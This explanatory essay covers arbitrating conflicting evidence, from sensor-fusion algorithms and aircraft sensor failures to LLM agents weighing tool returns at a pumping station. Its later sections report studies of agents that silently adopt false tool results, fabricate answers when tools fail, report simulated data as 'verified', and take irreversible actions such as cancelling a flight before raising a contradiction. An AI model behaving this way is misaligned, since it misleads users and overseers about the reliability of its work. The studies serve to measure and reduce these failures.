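| 1 | 10.0 to 12.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 to 13.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 to 14.0 |
| 4 | 12.5 to 16.0 |

At least three ranges must contain the true level. Gauges 1, 2 and 3 overlap between 11.5 and 12.0 metres, and gauges 2, 3 and 4 overlap between 12.5 and 13.0 metres. Gauges 1 and 4 don't overlap, so one of them is faulty, but we can't tell which from the ranges. Marzullo's method returns the shortest single range that covers both possibilities, 11.5 to 13.0 metres. With inverse-variance weighting, such a conflict would not increase the reported uncertainty.

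In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to show that the result always contains the true value, as long as no more gauges are faulty than the method assumes. But a small change in a reading can change the result abruptly. If gauge 4's range started at 13.00 metres, three ranges would still meet at that point and the result would be 11.5 to 13.0, but if it started at 13.01, the result would shrink to 11.5 to 12.0. Rushby generally prefers a method by Schmid and Schossmaier in which small changes in the readings produce only small changes in the result. When one gauge may be faulty, that method's result runs from the second-highest lower limit to the second-lowest upper limit, which gives 11.5 to 13.0 in both cases.

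A controller may need a single number as well as a range. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, published in 1996, takes the regions where enough gauges' ranges overlap and averages their midpoints, weighting each by the number of gauges that cover the region. In the example, the midpoints are 11.75 and 12.75, each with three gauges, so the estimate is 12.25 metres. Only the ranges from gauges 2 and 3 include that value, so it can't be the true level if at most one gauge is faulty. It is still a reasonable compromise, because it is at most 0.75 metres from the true level.

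Brooks and Iyengar designed the algorithm for networks where every computer collects the ranges and a faulty source may send different ranges to different computers. Like Byzantine agreement, it requires fewer than a third of the sources to be faulty. Suppose gauge 4 is the faulty one and sends "12.5 to 16.0" to one computer but "8.0 to 11.7" to another. The first computer still gets 12.25 metres and the second gets 11.57, so they differ by about 0.7 metres. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compares methods of this kind by the largest disagreement that faulty inputs can cause.

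All these guarantees depend on choosing wide enough ranges. If each working gauge's range contains the truth 95% of the time, and the misses are independent, two or more of four gauges miss it in 1.4% of cases. In those cases the guarantee fails even though no gauge is broken.

### When sources rule out each other's answers

Dempster's rule combines evidence about distinct possibilities, such as which part has failed. It belongs to a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, a source can leave some of its belief uncommitted. For example, a sensor might assign 70% of its belief to "open" and 30% to "open or closed". The 30% represents ignorance and doesn't count as evidence for "closed". To combine two sources, the rule multiplies their beliefs for every pair of answers, discards the pairs whose answers contradict each other, and rescales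 the rest so that they total 100%.

Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rescaling with an example in which two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Each doctor rules out the other's main diagnosis, so a tumour is the only diagnosis they both consider possible, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling raises this to 1, making a tumour 100% certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

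The usual reply is that the inputs are at fault. If each doctor is completely reliable, the first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Ordinary probability would give the same answer. Real doctors make mistakes, so each opinion should leave some belief uncommitted to any diagnosis. If each doctor is treated as 90% reliable, the same rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and a tumour only 1%, with 5% uncommitted.

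The reply is sound, but an operator can still make Zadeh's mistake by entering a zero where the evidence only makes an answer unlikely. Rescaling also hides how much the sources conflict. In the original example, the rule discards 99.99% of the combined belief as contradictory before rescaling. An arbiter that keeps this figure can use it like the consistency test for numerical readings and, when it is high, look for a faulty source instead of accepting the result.

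### One faulty unit out of three

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of three units that supply flight data had begun sending intermittent false values, or spikes. The unit probably produced many of the spikes by attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The other two units worked normally throughout.

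The critical measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers compared all three values but normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed too much from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled an isolated spike well, but a second spike could get through if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the remembered value expired.

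Two of the three units were correct throughout, and the comparison detected the first spike. The failure came from how the computers responded to it. The median of the three values would have stayed between the two correct ones, however large the spikes were.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations all missed this flaw during development. The accident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which the flaw led to a pitch-down command. To repair it, Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check on how each unit's values vary over time (ATSB, 2011). If the check detects a problem, the computers reject that unit for the rest of the flight.

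### Two frozen sensors against one

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao for Munich with 109 people aboard. The *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, the German accident investigator, describes how two of the plane's three angle-of-attack sensors froze during the climb, one at 4.2° and the other a minute later at 4.6°, while the third kept working.

The flight computers compared each value with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. When two sensors are wrong by similar amounts in the same direction, the correct one is furthest from the average and so the most likely to be rejected. For example, if the true angle were 1°, the average would be 3.3°. The frozen sensors would differ from it by 0.9° and 1.3°, and the correct one by 2.3°.

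The computers used only sensors 1 and 2 as long as both passed the test. They also lower the nose to prevent a stall when the angle of attack passes a limit, which falls as the aircraft gets faster. The limit fell below the false angle, and the nose dropped when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent by pulling the control stick all the way back.

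The computers formally rejected the third sensor about a minute after the autopilot was off. They were already ignoring its value, so the rejection didn't cause the dive, but it did mislead people. A fault message named the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit connected to it if necessary. The crew tried this without success. The technicians later realised that the other two sensors might have frozen. Almost an hour after the dive, the crew switched off the second unit. This put the aircraft in a simpler control mode, and they could finally stop pulling on the stick.

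Using the median would not have helped, because the median would have been one of the frozen values. Checking for changes over time might have helped, because a working sensor's vane moves with the airflow, and the first sensor's value had been constant for seven minutes before the dive.

Frozen sensors can easily agree, because they may stop at nearly the same time in the same airflow. In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France, killing all seven people aboard. Flight Safety Foundation recounts that two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at 4.2° and 3.7° after water entered them during an improper rinse. These values were too low when the aircraft slowed down, so the stall protection never activated. The third sensor triggered a stall warning, but the crew couldn't recover. A rule issued by the US Department of Transportation describes another flight on which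 all the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during a climb, so comparing the three could not have found a correct value.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2015) warned that in the worst case, pilots would be unable to stop such a dive even with the stick fully back. The European regulator ordered airlines to replace the affected types of sensor in the captain's and first officer's positions with one designed to cope better with heavy rain. One of the old types could remain in the third position. EASA's stated reason was susceptibility to bad weather, but having a different design in the third position may also make all three sensors less likely to fail together.

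### Do disagreeing sensors make cars less safe?

Makers of driverless cars disagree about whether to combine different kinds of sensors, whose readings can conflict. Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) quotes Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." He asked which sensor should take precedence when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, and argued that the ambiguity increases risk. Electrek also published a 2021 message in which Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed.

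Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, replied in a 2026 talk that the sensors complement each other. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* summarises his argument that a leaf, for example, can block a camera, and that a system with weak sensors stops getting safer too early. Dolgov accepted that cameras alone may be enough to roughly match human drivers, but not to be much safer.

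Musk's argument is correct when software misjudges a sensor's accuracy. Suppose a camera measures distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a radar with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Combining them with the right weights lowers the standard deviation only slightly, to 0.98 metres. If the software assumes they are equally good and averages them, the standard deviation rises to 2.5 metres, much worse than the camera alone. But correcting the weights could fix this without removing the radar.

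The choice is harder when the car must decide whether there is an obstacle ahead. Suppose each of two independent sensors misses 1% of obstacles and reports an obstacle in 0.1% of clear scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes needlessly in 0.2% of clear scenes. If it brakes only when both do, needless braking almost disappears, but it misses 2% of obstacles. A second sensor can therefore reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other, and the best rule depends on how much harm each mistake causes.

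These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent, which is more plausible for a camera and a radar than for two cameras facing the same low sun. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes evidence that cameras have such weaknesses. In October 2024, US regulators began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Rain, snow and fog can also interfere with lidar, but they affect radar much less. The crashes show how cameras can fail, but estimating how often they fail would require the number of miles driven in such conditions.

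Miller concludes from crash records that combining sensors works better than using cameras alone. As of late 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers had. Tesla reported about 82% fewer major collisions, but with a human supervising the system. Tesla's robotaxi trial in Austin had three crashes in about its first 7,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be from one every 800 miles to one every 11,000 miles.

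Even much larger numbers would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in their software, maps, choice of roads, supervision and definitions of a crash. Their designs may also be converging. Miller reports that Tesla reintroduced radar in late 2023, though this is hard to reconcile with Musk's 2025 statement that the company turned off its radars to increase safety.

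A fairer test would be to train the same software with and without lidar and radar, then run both versions on the same recorded drives. Engineers could count how often the extra sensors corrected a mistake and how often they caused one. None of the crash figures comes from such a comparison.

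## When should a sensor overrule the agents?

There are good reasons to side with a sensor when it conflicts with the agents. It responds directly to the physical world, so an ambiguous log entry can't affect its reading. It doesn't share the agents' training, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake common to copies of one base model. Engineers can also test it in advance, for example by sending a known volume of water through a flow meter.

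A sensor should not always overrule the agents, because it measures only one thing. Flow usually means the valve is open, but water could also reach the sensor through a bypass pipe, and an agent that has read the plumbing plans may know this.

At the pumping station, the three agents' reports total −0.50, which gives a 38% probability that the valve is open. The flow sensor is right 98% of the time when it works. If its errors are independent of the agents', its reading of "open" adds ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. The total becomes 3.39, and the probability of "open" rises to 97%. This one reading has as much weight as all three agents would have if they agreed.

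Suppose some water runs through the open valve even when the pump is off, so the reading is available before the pump starts. If a mistaken start is ten times as bad as a mistaken wait, starting the pump requires a 91% probability of "open", so 97% is enough.

### How a small chance of failure limits a reading

The sensor is 98% accurate only when it works. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is stuck at "flow", the reading that indicates an open valve. The probability of a "flow" reading is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 = 98.1% if the valve is open and 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 6.9% if it is closed. The weight of the reading falls to ln(0.981/0.069) = 2.65, and the probability that the valve is open falls to 90%, so the pump should now wait.

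A more accurate sensor would barely help. Even if it never made a mistake while working, it would still have a 5% chance of being stuck at "open" when the valve was closed, so its weight would be only ln(1/0.05) = 3.00. If the chance that a sensor is stuck at the value it shows is q, its reading can't have a weight above ln(1/q). A reading of "closed" would keep its full weight of 3.89, because a sensor stuck at "open" can't produce it. Operators should find out which way a sensor tends to fail.

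Repeating the reading doesn't remove the limit, because a stuck sensor gives the same answer every time. If a working sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next, a second "open" raises the weight only from 2.65 to 2.95. More identical readings lower the weight, because a working sensor that errs 2% of the time should give about two wrong readings in 100. If all 100 readings were "open", that would suggest the sensor is stuck, and the probability of "open" would be only 68%.

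*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in police line-ups. It assumes that a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, if the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain.

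A test that changes the true state is more useful than another reading. A program could briefly shut a second valve on the same pipe. If the reading drops to zero, the sensor isn't stuck, and the probability of "open" returns to 97%.

### Three agents reading one sensor

Suppose A, B and C all report "open" because all three have read the flow sensor. They have only one reading between them. A reading is right 98% of the time, so the probability that the valve is open is 98%, or 93% after allowing for the 5% chance that the sensor is stuck. An arbiter that mistakenly counted three independent readings would be 99.999% sure.

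Reports from one source can add some evidence if the agents make separate mistakes in reading it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact weight of three agreeing reports that are each right 65% of the time. The reports count as three if their errors are independent, as 1.7 independent reports if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, as 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and as one if the reports are identical.

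Telling the arbiter to count each source once discards whatever the extra reports add. When Shao and colleagues gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both models followed it in all 744 cases with independent errors. The models had weighed the reports almost perfectly without the instruction, so following it made their probabilities less accurate. The instruction worsened Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when errors were independent and improved them when the reports were copies. The prompts stated how closely the reports were related, which a real arbiter would seldom know.

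Agents can't tell from the text of reports whether they come from independent sources. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out that identical reports may come from separate observations, and that very different ones may paraphrase a single document. He had a language model extract a value from the same document up to 32 times, then combined the results as if they were independent. The true value fell within the estimate's stated range 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. A program that grouped similar reports to remove duplicates helped little. Changing how the reports were written altered the number of groups it found by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by only 0.04.

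*Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that they consistently preferred some types of source to others, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents that shared a feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they took a majority vote or used a judge that could read the original material.

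Each report should therefore carry a record of where it came from.

| Entry in the record | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Flow sensor 2 | B and C have both read the same sensor |
| Time of measurement | 13:05, in a message sent at 14:05 | The reading is an hour old |
| Processing | Averaged over the past hour, then summarised by C | The average still shows flow although the valve closed ten minutes ago |

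*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a rule for using such records: treat two claims as independent only if both trace back to accepted sources and have none in common. The rule catches copied reports, but not the errors that agents share because they run on the same base model.

Agents shouldn't write these records themselves. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models give a claim more weight when it names a privileged source, even if nothing confirms the claim came from there. Instead, the software that reads the sensor can attach and sign the record before any agent sees the value.

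### What agents do with false results

A tool return is what an agent gets back when it calls a search engine, a program, a sensor interface or another agent. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models would trust wrong returns from three tools. They replaced the answers in web search results with plausible false ones, such as a former German chancellor named as the current one. They also put false claims into another agent's summaries of documents, and changed the size and sometimes the sign of numbers from a program that did arithmetic.

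The table shows the percentage of final answers in which the models used the false content. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | All questions | Questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Another agent's summary | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Arithmetic program | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false search results. Even on questions they could answer on their own, they adopted between 33% and 40%.

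Following a false result can be good judgement. An agent that is right 70% of the time on its own should usually follow a search tool that is right 95% of the time, even though the tool will sometimes mislead it. The experiment counts only cases in which the tool was wrong, so it can't show whether the agents trusted tools too much overall. It is harder to excuse the 12.6% of cases in which models accepted search results that made no sense, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

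The agents also rarely told users about their doubts. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models adopted a wrong number from the arithmetic program, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of cases and the correct value in at least 64%. Yet across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search results or numbers warned the user. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, found that when an agent's stored memories contradicted its written procedures, the agent didn't mention the contradiction in 89% of 1,383 runs, although many of those conflicts were about instructions and not facts.

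An arbiter that receives only an agent's final answer does not see the original tool return or any conflict the agent noticed. Operators can reduce this loss by having the software forward the tool return with each report and by giving agents a separate field for recording conflicts.

### Prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried several instructions on six of the models. Telling the models to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the use of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, and of false numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%. It didn't make the models less accurate when the tools returned correct results. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the use of false search results further, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy when the tools returned correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

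Further checks probably had little effect because they rarely brought independent evidence. The researchers had set one false answer for each question, so another search would often return the same error. Rereading a stuck sensor likewise repeats the same error.

Reliability labels had little effect on whether the models used false search results. The models used them 70.3% of the time when the software marked them "Low" reliability and 74.9% of the time when it marked them "High". An arbiter that multiplied each source's weight by its measured reliability would respond far more strongly to differences in reliability. Operators who know how reliable a source is should therefore put that figure into a calculation instead of leaving a model to interpret it.

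### Loud and quiet failures

Some faults produce an error message, while others produce a wrong value that looks normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two in 1,920 trials with six models. In each faulty trial, the software introduced one fault into a multi-step task. It either returned an error or silently altered a result, for example by changing a number by 20–60%.

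The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value and no error message. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing had gone wrong, so the wrong values raised the rate by only about 32 percentage points. An agent's failure to report a problem with a reading is therefore weak evidence that the reading is correct.

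Telling the models to check briefly whether each result was as expected didn't improve detection, though Kraishan tested this on only one pair of models. Versions of the models that reasoned before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than versions that didn't. The reasoning versions changed their next action more often but were no more likely to complete the task.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that reasoning helped. They ran four agents through 2,100 trials with faulty files, databases and web services. The agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of trials, and in 25.6% when the researchers removed the step-by-step reasoning. Kraishan measured different outcomes and compared separately trained models. Kaynar and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better by running the same models with and without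 it.

Incomplete data caused the most false answers. When a tool returned only part of the data an agent requested, 38.3% of trials ended in a false answer, compared with 15.3% when the system refused access to a file. In one case, an agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that used ordinary code to check the agent's answer against what the tools had returned, and used a stronger model to supervise the agent's steps. The monitor reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data were incomplete. The $32,000 total matched the rows the agent had received, so comparing the two couldn't expose the error, but a separate count of the rows could have.

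Comparing an agent's report with the sensor's log can show that the agent made up or misread a value, but finding a faulty sensor requires evidence from another source. Such evidence is often already available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that most of the records contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if an agent had used it.

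### How presentation affects trust

Models can also trust a sensor too little. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) tested four small models on sensor data that contradicted a user's statement. For instance, motion data indicated that the user was walking when the user claimed to be sitting at a desk. When the data was raw numbers, the models followed the sensor in at most 1.6% of cases. With readable health data, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beside a normal value of 65, they did so in 5% to 55% of cases, depending on the model.

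The raw data looked like "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", which most people couldn't interpret either, and the models had to answer immediately without reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence that models prefer people to instruments, but it does suggest that software should translate a reading before passing it to a model. For example, "Flow is 12 litres per second, and a closed valve gives 0" is more useful than a raw voltage.

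In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested which cues models use to choose between sources. They gave seven small open models a series of measurements and a written summary that supported opposite predictions. The models followed the more recent source fairly consistently but were worse at discounting a source that the prompt had marked as unreliable. This may be partly reasonable, since the unreliable series was only missing half its values and could still show a clear trend.

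The models did worst when a forecasting tool contradicted the measurements. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same measurements, so its forecast added no new observation. Yet when the measurements came first and the forecast last, some models were almost never right. Putting the measurements last improved accuracy substantially.

Favoring recent evidence is risky when a sensor is stuck, because the sensor keeps sending its old value with a new timestamp. An arbiter should therefore record when a reading last changed as well as when it arrived.

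Yang and colleagues' models accepted false search results too readily, while Zhang and colleagues' models made almost no use of raw sensor data. In both cases, how much a model relied on a source depended partly on how the information looked. A fixed calculation avoids this problem, as long as the operator has measured how reliable each source is.

Most of this evidence comes from software tools and simulated data, not deployed physical sensors. *Alpha* (2026) introduces a system for testing robot arms controlled by language models by deliberately introducing faults. It notes that existing evaluations mostly measure success when nothing goes wrong, but its own tests are also simulated. The error rates above may not carry over to a pumping station. A model may know who the German chancellor is, but it has no prior knowledge of whether a particular valve is open. Physical sensors also drift,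 freeze and pick up noise, and a program can check for these faults over time, as the frozen aircraft sensors showed.

### Checking before repeating an action

A fresh sensor reading is especially useful when an agent doesn't know whether its own command worked. Suppose an agent tells a pump to add 10 litres of chlorine to a tank and receives no reply. The command may have failed, or the pump may have added the chlorine and the reply was lost. Repeating the command could double the dose, so the agent should first check how much chlorine has left the supply tank.

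*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this approach on two simulated office tasks. When faults were common, an agent that retried immediately repeated an action that had already taken effect in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. When the software checked the actual state before retrying, the figure fell to 20% on both. Each method had only 25 runs per task, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

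The check has to cover the whole intended result. An invoice can exist but contain the wrong amount, and the chlorine pump can run without delivering 10 litres. The check should also be able to return "unknown", because a change may take time to appear. In that case the agent should wait and check again before repeating the command. If each command has a unique number, the pump can ignore a second copy.

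### A rule for the pumping station

The weight of the sensor's reading depends mainly on the chance that the sensor is stuck. The table shows how that chance affects the probability that the valve is open, given the agents' original reports.

| Chance that the sensor is stuck at "flow" | Weight of its reading | Probability that the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.89 | 97% |
| 1% | 3.49 | 95% |
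| 5% | 2.65 | 90% |
| 20% | 1.52 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.66 | 54% |

The pump can start only if the probability of "open" is at least 91%, which requires the chance that the sensor is stuck to be below 4%. The reading makes "open" the more likely state as long as that chance is below 59%. A sensor can therefore be reliable enough to change the group's best guess but not to justify a risky action.

The operator can estimate the chance from maintenance records. Suppose sensors of this type stick at "flow" once in 1,000 days on average, and nobody notices until the next test. The chance is close to zero just after a test and reaches 4% about 40 days later. This gives the arbiter a simple rule:

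- **Defer** to the sensor if it passed a test within the past 40 days and nothing else suggests a fault.
- **Cross-check** it if the last test was longer ago, by shutting the second valve briefly or reading an instrument of another kind.
- **Distrust** it if it fails the test, shows an impossible value or stays constant when the flow should have changed. The arbiter then leaves out its reading and returns to the agents' 38%.

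The 40 days apply only to the original reports, because the agents' reports are also evidence about the sensor. If all three agents independently reported "closed", a 5% chance that the sensor was stuck would rise to 57%, and the probability that the valve was open would be only 22%. The agents should then overrule the sensor. But if B and C had copied A, the valve would still more likely be open than closed, with a probability of 61%. Neither probability of an open valve would be high enough to start the pump, so the arbiter would have to cross-check the sensor or, if it couldn't do that in time, treat the conflict as unsettled.

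## What should happen when the conflict cannot be settled?

At the pumping station, a failed sensor test leaves the arbiter with only the agents' original reports and a 62% probability that the valve is closed. The arbiter doesn't have to act on such a weak conclusion, because it can escalate the conflict in five ways even when no person is available.

| Option | At the pumping station | What it brings |
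|---|---|---|
| Fresh measurement | Read a pressure gauge that no agent has used | New evidence about the valve |
| Different model or tool | Have another developer's model read the raw log | New evidence, if its errors differ from the agents' |
| Delay | Wait ten minutes for the next scheduled reading | New evidence, if a reading is due |
| Reversible action | Run the pump at its lowest speed for five seconds | Less damage if the valve is closed, and a pressure change that shows its state |
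| Safe state | Stop the pump and supply the town from the reservoir | No evidence, but little harm whichever report is true |

The short test run is attractive because it limits the damage and produces evidence. But an action is reversible only for a while. A pump running against a closed valve may be unharmed after five seconds but may be ruined after five minutes.

### What a further check is worth

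Suppose the station must start the pump if the valve is open, or open a bypass if the valve is closed, and either wrong choice causes a loss of 100. Acting on "closed" now has an expected loss of 38. A perfect check would remove that loss, so it is worth up to 38. Entering a safe state is better than acting now if it causes a loss of less than 38.

An imperfect check is worth less than a perfect one, and it is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. If an independent check is right 90% of the time, the arbiter should follow either result, and the expected loss falls to 10, so the check is worth 28. If the check is right only 60% of the time, "closed" remains more likely even after a result of "open", so the arbiter gains nothing by checking.

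Correlated errors reduce the value further. Suppose the arbiter consults a fourth agent, D, which is right 90% of the time overall but wrong half the time when A is wrong. When A is right, D is wrong only 5.6% of the time. In this conflict, A has a 38% chance of being wrong, so D's chance of error is 0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 5.6% = 22%. D's opinion is therefore worth 16, rather than the 28 an operator would expect after measuring D's accuracy only on ordinary cases.

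| Check | Accuracy in this conflict | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 38 |
| 90% accurate overall, independent | 90% | 28 |
| 90% accurate overall, shares half of A's errors | 78% | 16 |
| 90% accurate overall, always agrees with A | 62% | 0 |
| 60% accurate overall, independent | 60% | 0 |

Checks are also less valuable when the safe state causes little loss. If that loss is 10, the arbiter should act only when it is more than 90% sure. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the safe state's loss to the loss from a mistake. At 62%, the station should enter the safe state, and even a perfect check can save only 10. The independent 90% check is now worth about 2. If it returns "closed", the probability of "closed" rises to 94%, so the station can act. If it returns "open", the probability of "open" is only 85%, so the station stays in the safe state.

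### A different model as tie-breaker

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used a different model to settle disagreements between agents. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about future events. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt, later searched the web to answer each question. They disagreed on 131, which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 then decided. When two of the three had agreed, Opus overruled them 26% of the time, or on about 30 questions. This step added only 131 runs to the original total of nearly 4,500.

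Opus may be wrong when it overrides the majority. A human forecaster checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors, but a sample of that size would contain only about nine disputed questions, too few to show whether Opus or the majority was right more often.

Opus did identify some questions that the system should have annulled, for example because a government shutdown had stopped the collection of the necessary data. It annulled five, whereas the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues observed that the Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

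### When to abstain

Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, proposes a rule for conflicts between two diagnoses of a machine. A statistical program names a likely fault from vibration data. A language model that can read charts then sees the program's diagnosis and the data, and gives its own. The system compares their calibrated confidence:

1. If the diagnoses agree and the higher confidence is at least θ, the system accepts them.
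2. If they differ, the system accepts the language model's diagnosis, provided its confidence is at least θ and exceeds the program's by at least Δ.
3. Otherwise the system abstains, which triggers a manual review or the collection of more data.

In one of Wu's cases, the program was 46.6% confident of a gear fault, and the model was 85% confident that a part was loose. If θ is 80% and Δ is 20 percentage points, the system accepts the model's diagnosis, which was correct. If the program had been 70% confident, the system would have abstained.

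The rule never chooses the program's answer in a conflict. If the program's confidence is 99% and the model's is only 50%, the system abstains, even if the program has the better record. The rule can also accept the model's answer on too little evidence. Confidences of 80% for the model and 60% for the program pass both tests, but the earlier log-odds sum gives the model's answer a probability of only 73%. It would be better to combine the evidence first and then compare the result with a threshold based on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

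Wu's system was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the program alone. The difference mainly shows that the language model was much better at the task than the program. The test set had only about 210 samples, and Wu describes the data in one place as simulated and in another as coming from a real industrial environment.

### Agents that escalate too much or too little

An operator could instead let the agents decide when to escalate, but experiments suggest they do this badly. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight models on 600 scenarios built from sources such as accident reports. In each scenario, an agent receives a request and must comply, refuse or pass it to a higher authority. Each request came in four wordings, three of them designed to add pressure.

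A single agent escalated needlessly in 3.79% of the cases that called for compliance or refusal. When three specialists first considered policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and a fourth agent then decided, needless escalation rose to 28.27% and overall accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. All three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, so other groups may behave differently. The requests also raised questions of authority and risk more than questions of fact.

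The deciding agents often gave a lone specialist too much influence, and which recommendations they followed depended on the model. Mistral-Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B followed lone recommendations to comply 80.5% of the time. The operator, not the model, should determine whether one warning is enough to escalate. It can be enough when a missed danger would do far more harm than a needless check. For most models, a simple majority vote of the specialists led to fewer needless escalations than the deciding agent did.

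Agents also act when they should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task the agent should complete and a nearly identical one that contains a reason to stop, such as a file that gives its version as 2024 when the official register lists 2025. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

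The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight categories, with an average score of 28%, barely above the limit for random choice. The models were current in May 2026, and newer ones may do better. However, some newer models in the study completed more tasks than their predecessors but abstained correctly less often.

When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, agents that failed to stop had already seen it in a tool's output 74% of the time. Some noticed it too late. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents were also no more careful when their actions would change something, abstaining correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Ordinary code could prevent some of these failures by blocking irreversible commands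 until specified checks have passed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar pattern in its 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

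Agents retried, replanned or otherwise responded in 34 runs, but no response completely removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored. The study covered only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully. A language model did the labelling, and no human checked it.

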